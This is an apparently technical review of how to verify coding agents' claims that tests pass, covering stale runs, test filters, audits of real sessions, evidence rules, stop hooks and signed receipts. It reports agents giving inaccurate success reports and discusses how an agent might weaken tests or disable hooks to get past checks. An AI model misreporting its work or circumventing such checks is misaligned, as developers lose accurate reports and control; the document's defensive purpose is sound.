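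A checker also needs rules for output that has no final tally. *EnvPilot* (2026), which describes an agent that sets up software environments, counts a setup as failed if the agent never ran the tests, if the test program crashed or found no tests, or if the log ends without a tally. Those rules make sense for deciding whether an environment works, but a checker of success claims should be more careful with a missing tally, because the tests may have finished normally and the harness may have cut off the output.

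The counts have to come from the tool output, because an agent can get them wrong in its own text. The German article *Tests bestanden?* ("Tests passed?"; Cornelißen, 2026) recounts a user's complaint that Claude Code had reported "4966/4966 ALL PASSED" when 4,985 of 4,992 values had passed. The agent had lowered the total to 4,966. Anthropic closed the complaint as "not planned".

### Checking what changed after the run

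The 10:04 run tested a version of `parser.py` that no longer existed at 10:07. It is a stale run, meaning a real test run that took place before the last relevant edit. The log doesn't show whether the tests pass now, since the second edit may have broken them, had no effect, or even fixed something.

The basic check is to find the last relevant edit and require a test run that started after it. Similarly, Yang and colleagues used later evidence to judge a claim only if the evidence concerned the same target, conditions and state of the code, taking into account any changes in between.

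Timestamps are a rough substitute for comparing the code itself. If an agent runs the tests, tries an edit and then undoes it, the code is back in its tested state, but the timestamps make the run look out of date. A checker can avoid this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the files' contents, when the tests start and again when the agent reports. If the two hashes match, the agent is handing over the code it tested.

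### Checking which tests the command covered

An agent can legitimately filter tests while it is working, since waiting for all 412 after every small change to a parser would slow it down. Filtering becomes a problem when the agent reports a filtered run as a full one. Cornelißen lists the filter options to look for in several test programs, including `-k`, `--testNamePattern`, `-Dtest=`, `--tests` and `--changed`. A file name in the command also narrows the run.

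Agents can also exclude a particular test. In a session from *Over-Defense in Coding Agents*, 1 test failed and 27 passed in a run of one test file. The agent then reran the file, excluding one test by name, presumably the one that had failed. A checker that treats the last test command's result as the state of the tests, as *BOBA* does, could record a pass here.

Some filters don't appear in the command because they are set in configuration files, which test programs read from the project folder. *PCM* warns that the agent may have written those files. Commands such as `go test -run NONE` or `mvn test -DskipTests` run no tests and still return 0. So the checker should compare the number of tests that ran with an independent total, for example from an earlier full run. Cornelißen also suggests checking the duration, since 3,000 tests in two seconds would be suspicious.

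Agents often run the full test suite, make one more edit and then rerun only the tests closest to it. The full run then predates the final edit, and the later run covers only some of the tests, so neither supports "all tests pass" by itself. Together they are decent evidence, and an agent could accurately report both. A strict checker will still mark the claim as unsupported, which is correct as long as readers don't take "unsupported" to mean "false".

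### Returning a verdict

A claim is supported if a run that started after the last relevant edit covered the claimed tests and passed, according to the test program's own exit code or a complete set of counts. It is contradicted if such a run failed, or if the agent claims an action that a complete log shows it didn't take. If the log is complete but contains no adequate run, the claim is unsupported.

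The fourth verdict, undecidable, applies when the missing evidence could be in a part of the record that the checker can't see. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes checks that treat "I couldn't check" as a separate result. Without that option, a checker has to guess whether to record an unreadable log as a pass or a failure.

For the invented session, small changes in the report or the record lead to different verdicts:

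| Report | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "All 412 tests pass." | Unsupported | The only run covered 18 tests and came before the last edit |
| "I ran all 412 tests." | Contradicted | The output shows that the filter left out 394 |
| "The 18 parser tests passed before my last edit." | Supported | The counts show 18 passes and no failures |
| "All 412 tests pass," after a subagent worked on the task and its log was lost | Undecidable | The missing log could contain a full run |

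### Two audits of real sessions

Cornelißen summarises two audits in which developers checked their own agents' claims in this way. A team published the larger one on 23 October 2026 as issue 104504 on Claude Code's public issue tracker. The team compared 357 "tests pass" claims from 150 of its Claude Code sessions with the logged commands, exit codes, file changes and timestamps. By Cornelißen's account, a matching run supported 178 of the claims, 80 were unsupported, 5 contradicted and 92 undecidable.

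These categories add up to 355, so two claims are unaccounted for. Wherever they belong, they would move the failure rate by less than a percentage point. The undecidable claims matter far more:

| Treatment of the 92 undecidable claims | Unsupported or contradicted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 85 of 263 | 32.3% |
| Include them as sound | 85 of 355 | 23.9% |
| Include them as failures | 177 of 355 | 49.9% |

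The first row is the best single estimate if the undecidable claims resemble the others. They may not, because claims from long sessions with many subagents and background jobs are probably both harder to decide and more prone to error. The other two rows give the lower and upper bounds.

Of the claims the team could decide, only 5 (1.9%) were contradicted. A checker that looked only for contradictions would have missed the 80 unsupported claims, most of which seem to have followed a real test run. The team examined 36 of the unsupported claims more closely and found that 32 relied on stale runs.

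The team also found that agents had piped 1,514 of 2,084 test runs (73%) through `tail` or `head`. Unless pipefail was on, the exit codes of those runs are little evidence of whether the tests passed, and a checker that relied on them would have accepted failing runs as passes. Many of the runs will still have left a readable summary line, so the result was lost in fewer than 73% of runs.

Vinzenz Eiberger, a developer, published the smaller audit on 24 September 2026. It covers two weeks of Eiberger's own sessions with Claude Code and Codex. Of 101 claims that tests passed, 35 were untrue when the agent made them, and 34 of those relied on stale runs. "Untrue" is probably too strong for most of them, because a stale run doesn't show whether the tests would pass on the new code. Unless someone reran the tests, "unsupported" is more accurate.

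The two audits give similar rates, 32% and 35%, and in both the typical fault was a stale test run rather than an invented one. A checker that compared the time of the last test run with the time of the last edit would therefore catch most of the bad claims. Neither audit gives a general rate for coding agents. The team warns against using its rate as an estimate for other people's sessions, and Eiberger's sessions are all one person's work. Eiberger also had AI subagents classify the claims, so any claims they misread affect the result.

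The figures for stale runs also depend on which edits the audits treated as relevant. Cornelißen's sign of a stale run is that the last test command came before the last edit. If the audits applied that literally, some of the 66 stale runs may have been followed only by harmless edits, such as a corrected comment.

### Where the match goes wrong

When an agent runs tests in the background, the command's exit code doesn't show whether they passed. According to GNU, a background pipeline returns 0 immediately, while the tests are still running. The actual result arrives later, perhaps in a file the agent reads several steps on, and the checker has to match it to the original command. If the agent edits code while the tests are running, it may be impossible to tell which version a given test used, because Python loads each file only when it is first needed. The safe rule is to treat a run as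 stale if any relevant edit came after it started.

When a coding agent uses subagents, the evidence is spread over several logs. A checker that reads only the main log can miss a subagent's test run, or miss a subagent's edit and wrongly conclude that the tests ran after the last edit. Merging all the logs in time order fixes this, but deciding which logs belong together is not always simple. *Precise Records, Unstable Meanings* (Bosch, 2026) audited 41,495 transcript files from one deployment of coding agents and found that the files gave no validated measure of how long a session or task had lasted. Of 87 files that spanned more than eight hours, 46 fell below eight hours when the longest gap was removed. A checker that assumes each file is one task could match a claim with a test run from unrelated work.

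Short output limits what a checker can compare. In *BOBA*, at least 43 of 300 failures the study's grader found involved a test that the agent's own output had named and last shown as failing. A checker that tracked individual tests could have caught them from the log. The true number may be higher, because agents often print only a summary line and the study recorded at most 50 failing tests per request.

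Edits made by shell commands are harder to catch. An agent can change a file with `sed -i`, run a formatter over the whole project or restore an old version with Git, and the log will record a shell command instead of a call to the editing tool. A checker that counts only editing-tool calls can miss these changes and accept a test run that happened before them. A list of commands that change files would help, but it can't be complete, since any script can change files.

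Hashing the files solves this because it detects any change, including one made outside the session. In rulestack, for instance, three Claude Code sessions work in a single copy of a project, so one agent's edit can make another agent's test run stale without appearing in that second agent's log. But a hook or something similar has to record the hashes during the session, because the stored log may not be enough to reconstruct them later. The checker also has to ignore files that the tests write, such as caches, or every run will look stale.

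Irrelevant edits cause false alarms. If an agent runs all 412 tests and then fixes a spelling mistake in the README, the run is technically out of date but still good evidence that the tests pass. Developers will learn to ignore the checker if it raises too many of these alarms. The obvious solution is to exempt documentation and other files that contain no program code.

However, Holloran (2026), in *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, describes a case where such an exemption could have let a false claim through. Two agents each reorganised a project's CI configuration file and reported that the tests passed, but both pull requests then failed in CI. Some of the project's unit tests read that file and checked its job names, and the agents had renamed a job. A checker that exempted configuration files would have accepted a test run from before the renaming. Coverage tools might not have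 revealed the connection either, because they record which lines of code each test executes, and these tests read the file as data. It is safer to exempt only files that no test reads, but if the suite takes less than a minute, rerunning it is easier than identifying those files.

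## Instructions that require quoted evidence before a task counts as complete

Developers can also instruct the agent not to report a task as done until it has run the relevant check and can quote the output. An agent that complies will find some failures before it reports, and developers can look up the quoted output in the log.

Such instructions usually go in a rules file or a skill. A rules file is a text file in the project, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the model's context. A skill is a reusable set of instructions in its own file, with a short description of when to use it. The agent opens the skill when the description seems to fit the work, or when the user calls it by name.

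Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) recommends that developers list their exact build and test commands in CLAUDE.md, so that the agent doesn't have to infer them, and turn any check they keep doing by hand into a skill. In one example, a skill for creating web components ends with an instruction to run a linter (a program that looks for common coding mistakes) and fix any errors "before reporting completion". This requires the agent to run the check, but the agent can still report the result in its own words.

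### The five steps of a verification skill

Jesse Vincent, a developer who publishes as obra, wrote a stricter skill called *verification-before-completion*. It forbids any claim that work is complete, fixed or passing without "fresh verification evidence". Before making such a claim, the agent has to take five steps:

1. Identify the command that would prove the claim.
2. Run the full command again, even if an earlier run passed.
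3. Read all of the output, check the exit code and count the failures.
4. Verify that the output confirms the claim. If it doesn't, report the actual status, with evidence.
5. Only then make the claim, and include the evidence.

The second step targets stale runs, the most common fault in the two audits of real sessions. But the skill only requires the agent to have run the command "in this message". An agent that runs the tests, then edits the code and reports in a single response arguably meets that requirement, even though the test run is stale. Changing the wording to "after your last edit" would be safer.

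The skill also lists the evidence needed for other kinds of claim. To claim that a build succeeds, the agent needs exit code 0 from the build command, and a clean linter result is not enough. To claim that a bug is fixed, it must test the original symptom. A regression test must pass with the fix and fail without it, so the agent runs the new test, removes the fix, confirms that the test fails, restores the fix and runs the test again.

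This breadth is useful because few of the false claims that Yang and colleagues classified misreported a check's result. In their database case, testing the original symptom would have required restarting the server. The user did restart it and discovered that the repair had failed.

The first step is the weak point, because the agent decides which command would prove its claim. The agent that rebuilt the OpenCode plugin relied on a test that used a mock client. An agent that makes this mistake can follow the other four steps correctly and quote real output from a check that isn't enough to prove its claim.

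The skill tells the main agent to check a subagent's work by inspecting the diff instead of trusting the subagent's report. The diff shows what the subagent changed but not whether the tests pass, so the main agent should also run the tests itself.

### What a good rule asks for

The skill leaves the form of the evidence fairly open. A rule can be more specific about what the report must contain. For a Python project, it might read:

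```
After your last edit, run the whole test suite with `pytest`,
without filters or pipes. In your report, give:
- the exact command
- its exit code
- pytest's summary line, copied unchanged
- any files you changed after the run
- anything you did not check, and why
If you could not run the tests, write "not run" and give the reason.
```

Suppose the agent in the invented parser session from the previous section had ignored the first sentence of this rule but filled in the list accurately:

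| Item | What the agent would have written | What a reader could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Command | pytest with `-k parser`, piped into `tail -5` | The run was filtered, and the exit code may not be pytest's |
| Exit code | 0 | Very little, because of the pipe |
| Summary line | "18 passed, 394 deselected" | Most of the suite did not run |
| Changes after the run | `parser.py` | The run is stale |
| Not checked | The other 394 tests, and the last edit | Nothing supports "all 412 tests pass" |

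The developer would have seen every fault without opening the log.

The "not checked" item also covers a case that Vincent's skill misses. The skill treats words such as "should" and "probably" as signs that the agent is about to claim something it hasn't verified. That is sensible when the agent can run the check. When it can't, perhaps because it has no browser or lacks a password, an agent that has learned to avoid hedges may leave the matter out or state it as fact. A separate line for unchecked work lets the agent report what it couldn't verify. It also encourages the kind of hedge that Transluce's rubric accepts, one that names the specific gap.

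A rule that names a command has to be kept up to date. Requiring agents to quote the test summary line would have helped with the outdated command in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, because an agent can't copy a count of passing tests from a run that had none.

### Why copying a line might help

Holloran, who had been running a group of agents for five months, adopted such a rule after two agents reported passing tests for changes that then failed in CI. When asked how it had verified the tests, the first agent said it had read only the tail of the output. Holloran now requires agents to paste the test program's literal summary line, such as "Tests 3933 passed (3933)".

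Holloran argues that a person can compare this line with the CI log in five seconds, and that an agent can't produce it without finding the real end of the run. The second claim is too strong, since a model can make up a line. Holloran accepts that the rule doesn't make lying impossible but thinks it doesn't need to, because the failures "weren't deception" but "lossy summaries". By this Holloran means that the agents had seen real output and lost the important part when they condensed it. An agent is less likely to lose that part if it copies the line than if it paraphrases it.

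A fresh run of the tests just before the report also helps in long sessions, because the output is still in the agent's context and the agent doesn't have to rely on a compacted summary of an earlier run.

It is a little odd that the first agent missed the failure, because it had read the end of the output, where test programs usually print the summary line. Holloran doesn't explain this. Other output may have followed the summary, or the agent may have overlooked it. Either way, a rule that made the agent look for the line would probably have helped, though the agent could still have copied the line and skipped everything above it.

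Requiring exact quotes should fix much of the problem if agents misreport their results because they summarize output carelessly. The rule would help less if training has taught them to write reports that look successful, since they would then try to make the quoted evidence look right too.

The audits mostly fit Holloran's explanation, since the typical bad claim in them followed a real test run. Other cases fit it less well. For example, the agent that reported a deleted integration test as converted had mentioned the deletion in its own reasoning. obra is harsher than Holloran, telling the agent that skipping any of the five steps is "lying, not verifying". obra says the skill is based on "24 failure memories", including one in which undefined functions shipped. Neither developer gives figures from before and after introducing the rule.

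The rule costs little to try. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, an experiment with rules files, Sandeep Dhuri estimates that reading a 278-word file added about 3 cents to a three-step task that cost 77.5 cents on average with Claude Code. A file of neutral text of about the same length added roughly as much. Running the tests costs more, particularly if the suite is slow. But where Dhuri could read the tool calls, the agents had run the tests before every final message, even without a rules file. For agents like these, a rule that asks for the summary line adds little cost beyond that of writing the line.

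A broad rule can require much more checking. Vincent's skill applies before any positive statement about the state of the work, before each commit and before moving to the next task. An agent that follows it literally could run the same test suite many times in a session. Anthropic warns that chaining several verification skills can increase token use, and advises testing such chains before using them widely. A developer who mainly wants accurate final reports can apply the rule only to those reports.

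### Quotes that a reader can compare with the record

A quoted summary line is still text the model wrote, and it can be wrong even when it looks like program output, as with the "4966/4966 ALL PASSED" in the complaint Cornelißen recounts. A quote is much stronger evidence if the reader can compare it with the original output.

When an agent quotes a line of output, a person or a short program can search the tool outputs in the session log for that exact line. Without a quote, the checker has to work out which of perhaps dozens of commands the agent meant by "tests pass". The checks on coverage and later edits are still needed in either case.

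A quote can also lead to a clearer verdict. If a complete log contains no test run, a bare claim that "tests pass" is merely unsupported. But if the agent quotes a line as the output of a command and that line isn't in the log, the log contradicts the claim. Checking the log therefore makes it easier to catch an agent that invents evidence than one that offers none.

Pull request reviewers often can't check quoted evidence against the session log, which is normally on the developer's own machine. Without the log, a quoted line in the description is no better supported than "all tests pass", yet it looks more convincing. Requiring quoted evidence could therefore make reviewers less careful without making the reports more accurate. Storing the session with the commits, as Entire does, would let reviewers check the quotes.

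Holloran compares the quote with CI instead. If the agent's line shows every test passing and the CI log shows "1 failed", Holloran believes the CI log and examines that agent more closely. The two results are directly comparable only if the agent and CI ran the same checks. According to Holloran, most of the false reports came from honest agents that had run the wrong checks, and such an agent would quote an accurate but irrelevant line. Under their shared instructions, agents must therefore run the commands in the CI configuration rather than choose their own checks.

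### Why agents may not follow the rule

A rule is more text in the model's context, and other text there can outweigh it. The harness doesn't check whether the agent obeyed. Anthropic advises developers who add a check to a skill to run the skill on a fresh task and confirm that the new step runs, because the skill's description or earlier instructions may keep the agent from reaching it.

An agent may also follow the rule without properly checking its work. If it is told to run a verification command and quote the output, it can choose a quick command that returns 0. Naming the command in the rule prevents the simplest version of this, but the agent may have written the tests that the command runs.

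It is easy to see when an agent leaves out the quote, and a developer can send the report back or have a hook do so automatically. A missing "not checked" line is harder to interpret, because the agent may have checked everything or may have failed to notice a gap.

### What experiments with instructions have found

The closest experiments tested instructions about disclosure or rules files in general. None compared agents that had to quote evidence with agents that did not.

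The most encouraging result is that instructions added to Codex substantially reduced how often OpenAI's new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports this result, and also that the new models made such omissions more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under "Blocker Deception", and its overview describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

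This suggests instructions can change which problems an agent reports. But OpenAI tested its own models in its own harness, and mentioning an obstacle is different from quoting proof of success. Developers running the same models in another harness may need to write their own equivalent instruction.

OverclaimBench's results are less encouraging. Its prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their reviews, but agents that had left files unread seldom said so. The difference may arise because an agent that hits a missing file has an error message in its context, while an agent that never opens a file has no comparable record of the omission. If so, instructions will work better for failures the agent has seen than for work it forgot to do. Requiring a fresh test run would then help partly because any failure would appear in the agent's context.

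*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* tested a rules file directly, though the file had no rule requiring quoted evidence. Dhuri built twenty small web-server projects, each with a three-step task and tests hidden from the agents. Claude Code attempted all twenty, while Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model attempted about twelve each. The agents worked under three conditions: with no rules file, with the 278-word file of coding and security rules, and with a neutral file that contained no checkable rule.

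Dhuri recorded an over-claim when an agent's final message said the task was complete but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed:

| Condition | Completion claims | Over-claims |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 73 | 0 |
| Rules file | 72 | 11 |
| Neutral file | 64 | 0 |

All 11 over-claims came from Codex. The rules file required any operation that might be retried, such as a payment, to check for an idempotency key, an identifier the caller sends so that a repeated request doesn't take effect twice. Codex applied the requirement to operations the task had not mentioned, including one that issued access keys. Its code then rejected requests without the identifier, and the hidden tests never sent one. Codex's average score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points.

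All 11 reports would probably have satisfied an evidence rule, because Codex had run its own tests and accurately reported that they passed. In one step, it reported that all 17 tests passed, but the code passed only one of the three hidden tests. An attentive reader could have spotted the extra requirement, because the same report mentioned that issuing a key now required the identifier, though the summary line alone would only have reassured them.

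The effect is less well established than the table makes it look. The 11 steps come from only four projects, with later steps in each project building on the code from the first, and Dhuri ran each combination of agent, project and condition once. Codex's reading was also defensible, because the file told agents both to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement and to implement exactly what the task asked. The result shows how one badly fitting rule can mislead one agent, but it is not evidence that rules files generally cause false claims.

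In another case from the same study, OpenCode reported a task as complete and said that its one test passed, but the code failed all three hidden tests. Quoting the test count might have helped here, because "1 passed" would at least show readers how little the agent had tested.

Dhuri also looked at whether agents followed rules about forbidden actions, with mixed results. Without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all 5 runs. When the file prohibited using credentials it had not been given, no such token reached the service in 5 runs, although a separate filter blocked one attempt. Agents asked a person before a destructive action in 8 of 15 runs with the file and 11 of 15 without it. These samples are too small to establish either effect. Dhuri concludes that the file acted as advice, and an evidence rule in the same file would presumably be advice too.

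The same design could test a rule requiring quoted evidence. One group of agents would get the rule, another would get a neutral file of equal length, and a checker would compare every "tests pass" claim with the log. The checker should count invented quotes separately, in case the rule leads agents to replace vague claims with false evidence. If a third of claims are normally unsupported or contradicted, as in the two audits, about 110 claims per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to half that rate. The experiment would need more claims than this, because the calculation treats claims as independent and false claims cluster within reports.

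## Hooks and signed records that enforce the check

A rule that requires evidence works only if the model follows it. A hook doesn't depend on this, because the harness runs the script and acts on the result. If the script rejects the agent's attempt to stop, the agent has to keep working.

A hook can make a check happen every time, whereas an instruction only makes it more likely. Instructions still help, since extra ones made Codex omit fewer obstacles from its reports. *The AI agent said 'done'*, a post by a developer who wrote a set of such hooks, therefore goes too far when it argues that prompts don't fix the problem because no instruction can be strict enough for a model to obey it reliably.

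### How a stop hook works

Claude Code runs a stop hook each time the main agent finishes responding. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes the exchange between the harness and the script. In the invented parser session, it would go like this:

1. At 10:07, the model outputs "All 412 tests pass." and requests no more tool calls, which would normally end the loop.
2. Claude Code starts the hook's script and gives it the agent's final message and the location of the session log.
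3. The script reruns the tests, or searches the log for a run that supports the claim.
4. If the check succeeds, the script exits with 0 and the agent stops.
5. If the check fails, the script prints a reason, such as "The last test run came before the last edit," and exits with 2. Claude Code passes the reason to the model, which continues working.

The exit codes are easy to get wrong. In Anthropic's harness, an exit code of 2 keeps the agent from stopping, but most other errors let it stop. Pytest returns 1 when a test fails, so if a developer enters `pytest` directly as the hook's command, the hook runs every test but the agent can stop even if some fail. The hook needs a script that changes the 1 to a 2.

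### Rerunning the tests

For a Python project, a hook that reruns the tests can be very short:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
cd "$(git rev-parse --show-toplevel)" || exit 2
if ! output=$(pytest 2>&1); then
  echo "The test suite failed:" >&2
  echo "$output" | tail -n 20 >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

The script runs the whole suite and, if pytest returns anything except 0, sends the last 20 lines of output to the agent. The pipe into `tail` is harmless here because the script has already checked pytest's own exit code.

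The `cd` line is there because Claude Code starts hooks in the agent's current directory. If the agent had moved into a subfolder, a bare `pytest` might run only the tests in that folder. Claude Code supplies a variable with the project's location, but the variable still points to the original copy when the agent moves into a worktree (a second working copy of the repository). A hook that relied on it could test code the agent hadn't touched.

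In the parser session, this hook would run all 412 tests on the final code, so the stale run, the filter and the pipe would no longer matter. But it never reads the report, so it can't catch a wrong number or a claim about something the tests don't cover. It also sends an agent back to work when the agent honestly reports that three tests still fail and that it needs a decision from the user. An agent in that position might weaken the tests to get past the hook, so checking whether the test files have changed is worthwhile.

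Anthropic notes that stop hooks fire after every response, not only at the end of a task, so a ten-minute test suite would delay even the answer to a simple question. A script can avoid this by skipping the tests when the files' hash matches that of the last version that passed. Claude Code can also run a hook in the background and wake the agent if the hook fails, but by then the user may have acted on the agent's report.

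The post describes *TruthGuard*, a set of hooks by the developer spyrae. It runs the tests less often than the script above, before each Git commit instead of at each stop. It identifies the project's test program and blocks the commit if a test fails. It also blocks `git commit --no-verify`, which skips Git's own checks, and compares a file's hash before and after each edit to detect edits that changed nothing. Like the script, it doesn't read the agent's report, so an agent that claims the tests pass but never commits will not trigger a test run.

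In a two-day trial on one production project, TruthGuard blocked five commits with failing tests and three dangerous commands, and spyrae counted no false positives. The results show that the hook can stop bad commits, but they don't include a detection rate, the total number of commits, or how many blocked commits came with a false success claim.

TruthGuard's published configuration may also let some failures through. It limits the test run to 120 seconds. If the run takes longer, Claude Code cancels the hook, and the commit probably proceeds unless the developer has set the hook to block on failure. TruthGuard's exit-code check may not run when a command fails, because it is registered for the event that follows a tool call. According to Anthropic's current documentation, that event fires only after successful calls, and failed calls trigger a separate event.

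### Searching the log for evidence

*groundtruth*, by the developer vnmoorthy, is a stop hook that searches the log instead of running anything. It uses eight sentence patterns and 21 exceptions to find claims in the agent's last message, such as "the bug is fixed", "all tests pass" or "Done." If it finds a claim, it looks for evidence among the tool calls from the same turn (everything the agent did since the user's last message). A successful test, build or type check counts as evidence, and the hook recognizes more than 80 fragments of such commands. Reading a file to confirm that new code is there also counts. If the hook finds no evidence, it stops the agent from finishing.

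vnmoorthy demonstrates this with a prompt to create a file called `hello.txt` and end with the word "Done." Claude Code needed permission to write the file and didn't have it, but the agent still ended its message with "Done." The hook rejected this, and the agent then reported that its attempts to write the file had been blocked and that it had verified nothing. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, though the user had ordered the false claim in this case.

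vnmoorthy tuned the patterns on 1,272 turns from 50 sessions, all from one user. The first version flagged 30 turns, many of them academic prose such as "the paper is ready". After two rounds of changes, the hook flagged at most one. This shows that it rarely interrupts that user, but a hook that never flagged anything would do even better on the same measure. vnmoorthy doesn't report how many false claims it catches.

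A reworded claim can get past groundtruth. In *Epistemic Guard*, Maxwell (2026) tested a similar method, which used search patterns to find claims and then compared them with records of tool calls. It caught 30% of the ungrounded claims in a set of 250 cases and none of the 26 in a set of live agent runs. Maxwell's patterns were different from groundtruth's and served as a baseline for a competing method, so groundtruth may do better. But both methods share this weakness, and vnmoorthy acknowledges that a new phrasing can go undetected.

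Stale runs are probably a bigger gap. groundtruth checks that the evidence is in the same turn as the claim, but not that it came after the last edit. If an agent runs the tests, edits the code and reports success, all in one turn, the earlier run counts as evidence. Most of the bad claims in the two audits of real sessions relied on stale runs. groundtruth would be much more useful if it compared edit and test times, as the matching procedure does.

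### Asking another model whether the goal is met

Claude Code's `/goal` command lets a user set a condition for finishing, such as "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean". According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model each time the agent finishes a turn. That model decides whether the agent has met the condition, has not met it yet, or can never meet it. If the condition isn't met yet, the agent continues with the model's reason as guidance. The other two verdicts end the goal.

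This handles rewording well, because the evaluator doesn't need a list of phrases, and it works for conditions that no test suite covers. But the evaluator can't run commands or read files, so it can judge only what the agent has put in the conversation. In the parser session, the check would depend on the evaluator noticing that 394 tests hadn't run and that an edit followed the run.

Anthropic recommends that a condition specify a measurable end state, how to prove it, and any limits on what may change. For the parser session, a user might write: "After the last edit, `pytest` without filters or pipes exits 0, and no test file has changed." The agent has to produce output that the evaluator can check against the condition. Adding "or stop after 20 turns" keeps the agent from working indefinitely.

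OpenAI's Codex has a similar command, and its documentation also advises users to say how the agent should validate its progress. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes a version for the Hermes agent in which the evaluator judges from the agent's last response. The last response is much weaker evidence than the whole conversation, since it may contain only a confident but false report.

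A hook can also start a second agent with its own tools. In Anthropic's example, this agent runs the test suite before the main agent may stop. This setup combines a fresh test run with a model's judgement, but Anthropic still labels the feature experimental and recommends ordinary scripts for production.

The designs handle common situations differently:

| Situation | Rerunning the full suite | groundtruth's log search | Goal evaluator |
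|---|---|---|---|
| The last test run came before the last edit | Catches any failure the edit caused | Accepts the run if it was in the same turn | Depends on whether the model notices the order |
| A filter left out most of the tests | Runs them all | Accepts the run | Depends on the condition and the visible output |
| A pipe hid the exit code of a failing run | Catches the failure | Probably accepts the run | Can catch it if the output shows the failure |
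| The agent words its claim unusually | Makes no difference | May miss the claim | Makes little difference |
| The agent admits that tests fail | Sends it back anyway | Lets it stop if it makes no other claim | Sends it back unless the goal looks impossible |

### When blocking goes wrong

A hook that keeps an agent from stopping until a check passes can cause a loop if the agent can't fix the failure, for example when a test needs a database that isn't running. Claude Code lets the agent stop after a hook has blocked it eight times in a row. But the count resets whenever the agent calls a tool, so an agent that keeps trying new repairs may never reach the limit.

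Anthropic suggests preventing loops with the `stop_hook_active` field, which is true when the agent is already continuing because of a stop hook. The script reads this field first and lets the agent stop if it is true. groundtruth does the same. As a result, the hook checks only the first attempt to stop. After a rejection, the agent could make another edit and repeat the same claim, and the hook would let it stop.

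A better compromise is for the script to count its rejections and, after perhaps three, let the agent stop with a warning to the user that the check never passed. This keeps the agent from retrying indefinitely.

An agent could also get around a hook by removing it from the settings file or rewriting the script it runs, if it has permission to edit those files. A project's hooks are normally listed in a settings file inside the project, and Claude Code picks up changes to that file during a session. Organizations can put hooks in centrally managed settings, which project settings can't disable, but the script also needs to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

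### Signed receipts

A hook that searches the log depends on the log being accurate. *The AI agent said 'done'* recounts a complaint that Claude Code had shown output for commands it never ran, including a date in January 2025 when it was actually September. A hook could catch this by looking for the commands among the recorded tool calls, but not if the agent had altered the record.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes NabaOS, a system that signs the record. When the model requests a tool call, the runtime (the equivalent of a coding agent's harness) carries it out and creates a receipt. The receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, hashes of the inputs and output, the number of results, and some facts extracted from them, such as the sender of an email.

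The runtime then signs the receipt with HMAC, a method that combines data with a secret key to produce a short code:

signature = HMAC(key, identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)

Anyone with the key can recompute a receipt's authentication code and see whether the signed fields have changed. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key, so it can't create a valid receipt. If it cites a call that never happened, the lookup finds no receipt.

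The model also has to label each claim in its answer by its basis, such as direct tool output, inference or no evidence, and cite a receipt where there is one. A program compares the claims with the receipts. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, the program flags the claim.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 written scenarios in four languages, with simulated tools. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained one of six kinds of error that Basu had inserted on purpose:

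| Inserted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Citing a tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| Claiming that a tool found nothing when it had found something | 91.3% |
| Misstating a fact in the output | 89.1% |
| Misstating the number of results | 87.6% |
| Presenting an inference as tool output | 82.3% |
| Citing a web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms in 4% of the clean scenarios and about 12 milliseconds of added delay per response. Each kind of error appeared equally often, so the overall rate should match the average of the rates in the table, but that average is only 87%. It is also unclear why NabaOS missed almost 6% of the invented calls, since looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail.

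The scenarios involve things like emails and share prices, not software projects. Basu also acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than inserted ones. Still, the results show that comparing claims with structured records is fast and can work well when the errors are clear-cut.

The results show little about the value of the signatures, because none of the six kinds of error involved tampering. An unsigned log would reveal a missing call just as well if nobody had altered it. The signature matters when the agent or someone else could have changed the record afterwards. Even then, the signature formula leaves out the extracted facts and the result count, although Basu writes that the signature covers the count. Someone could therefore change the count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. Anyone who had kept the original output could still find the change by counting again.

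A signature also doesn't fix a misleading command. In the parser session, a receipt would prove that the agent ran `pytest -k parser 2>&1 | tail -5` at 10:04 and that the command returned 0, but it wouldn't prove the claim "All 412 tests pass".

### Tying a claim to one run

An agent can also attach a valid receipt to the wrong claim. For example, it might cite a real test run from yesterday, or from another branch, as evidence for today's code. Checking the claim and the receipt separately would not reveal the mismatch.

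Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this by computing one hash over everything that has to belong together:

joint hash = SHA-256(label, run, claim, position, evidence, version)

Here "run" is a hash of all recorded events, in order, up to the answer. "Claim" is a hash of the claim's exact words, and "position" is where they appear in the agent's answer. "Evidence" identifies the passage the agent cites, and "version" identifies the state of the source and the settings of the run. Changing any of these changes the joint hash, so a receipt moved to a different claim no longer matches.

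Hu and colleagues swapped parts between records 1,280 times, and the check detected 1,275 of the swaps. They also tested simpler designs on receipts moved to a different claim. A citation stored beside a separate log detected 18% of these moves, and adding a shared run number raised that to 23%. The joint hash detected 99%. Creating and checking the records took about two milliseconds per run.

The experiments used questions about documents, but the idea also applies to code. A receipt for a test run could include a hash of the project's files, which would expose the stale run in the parser session.

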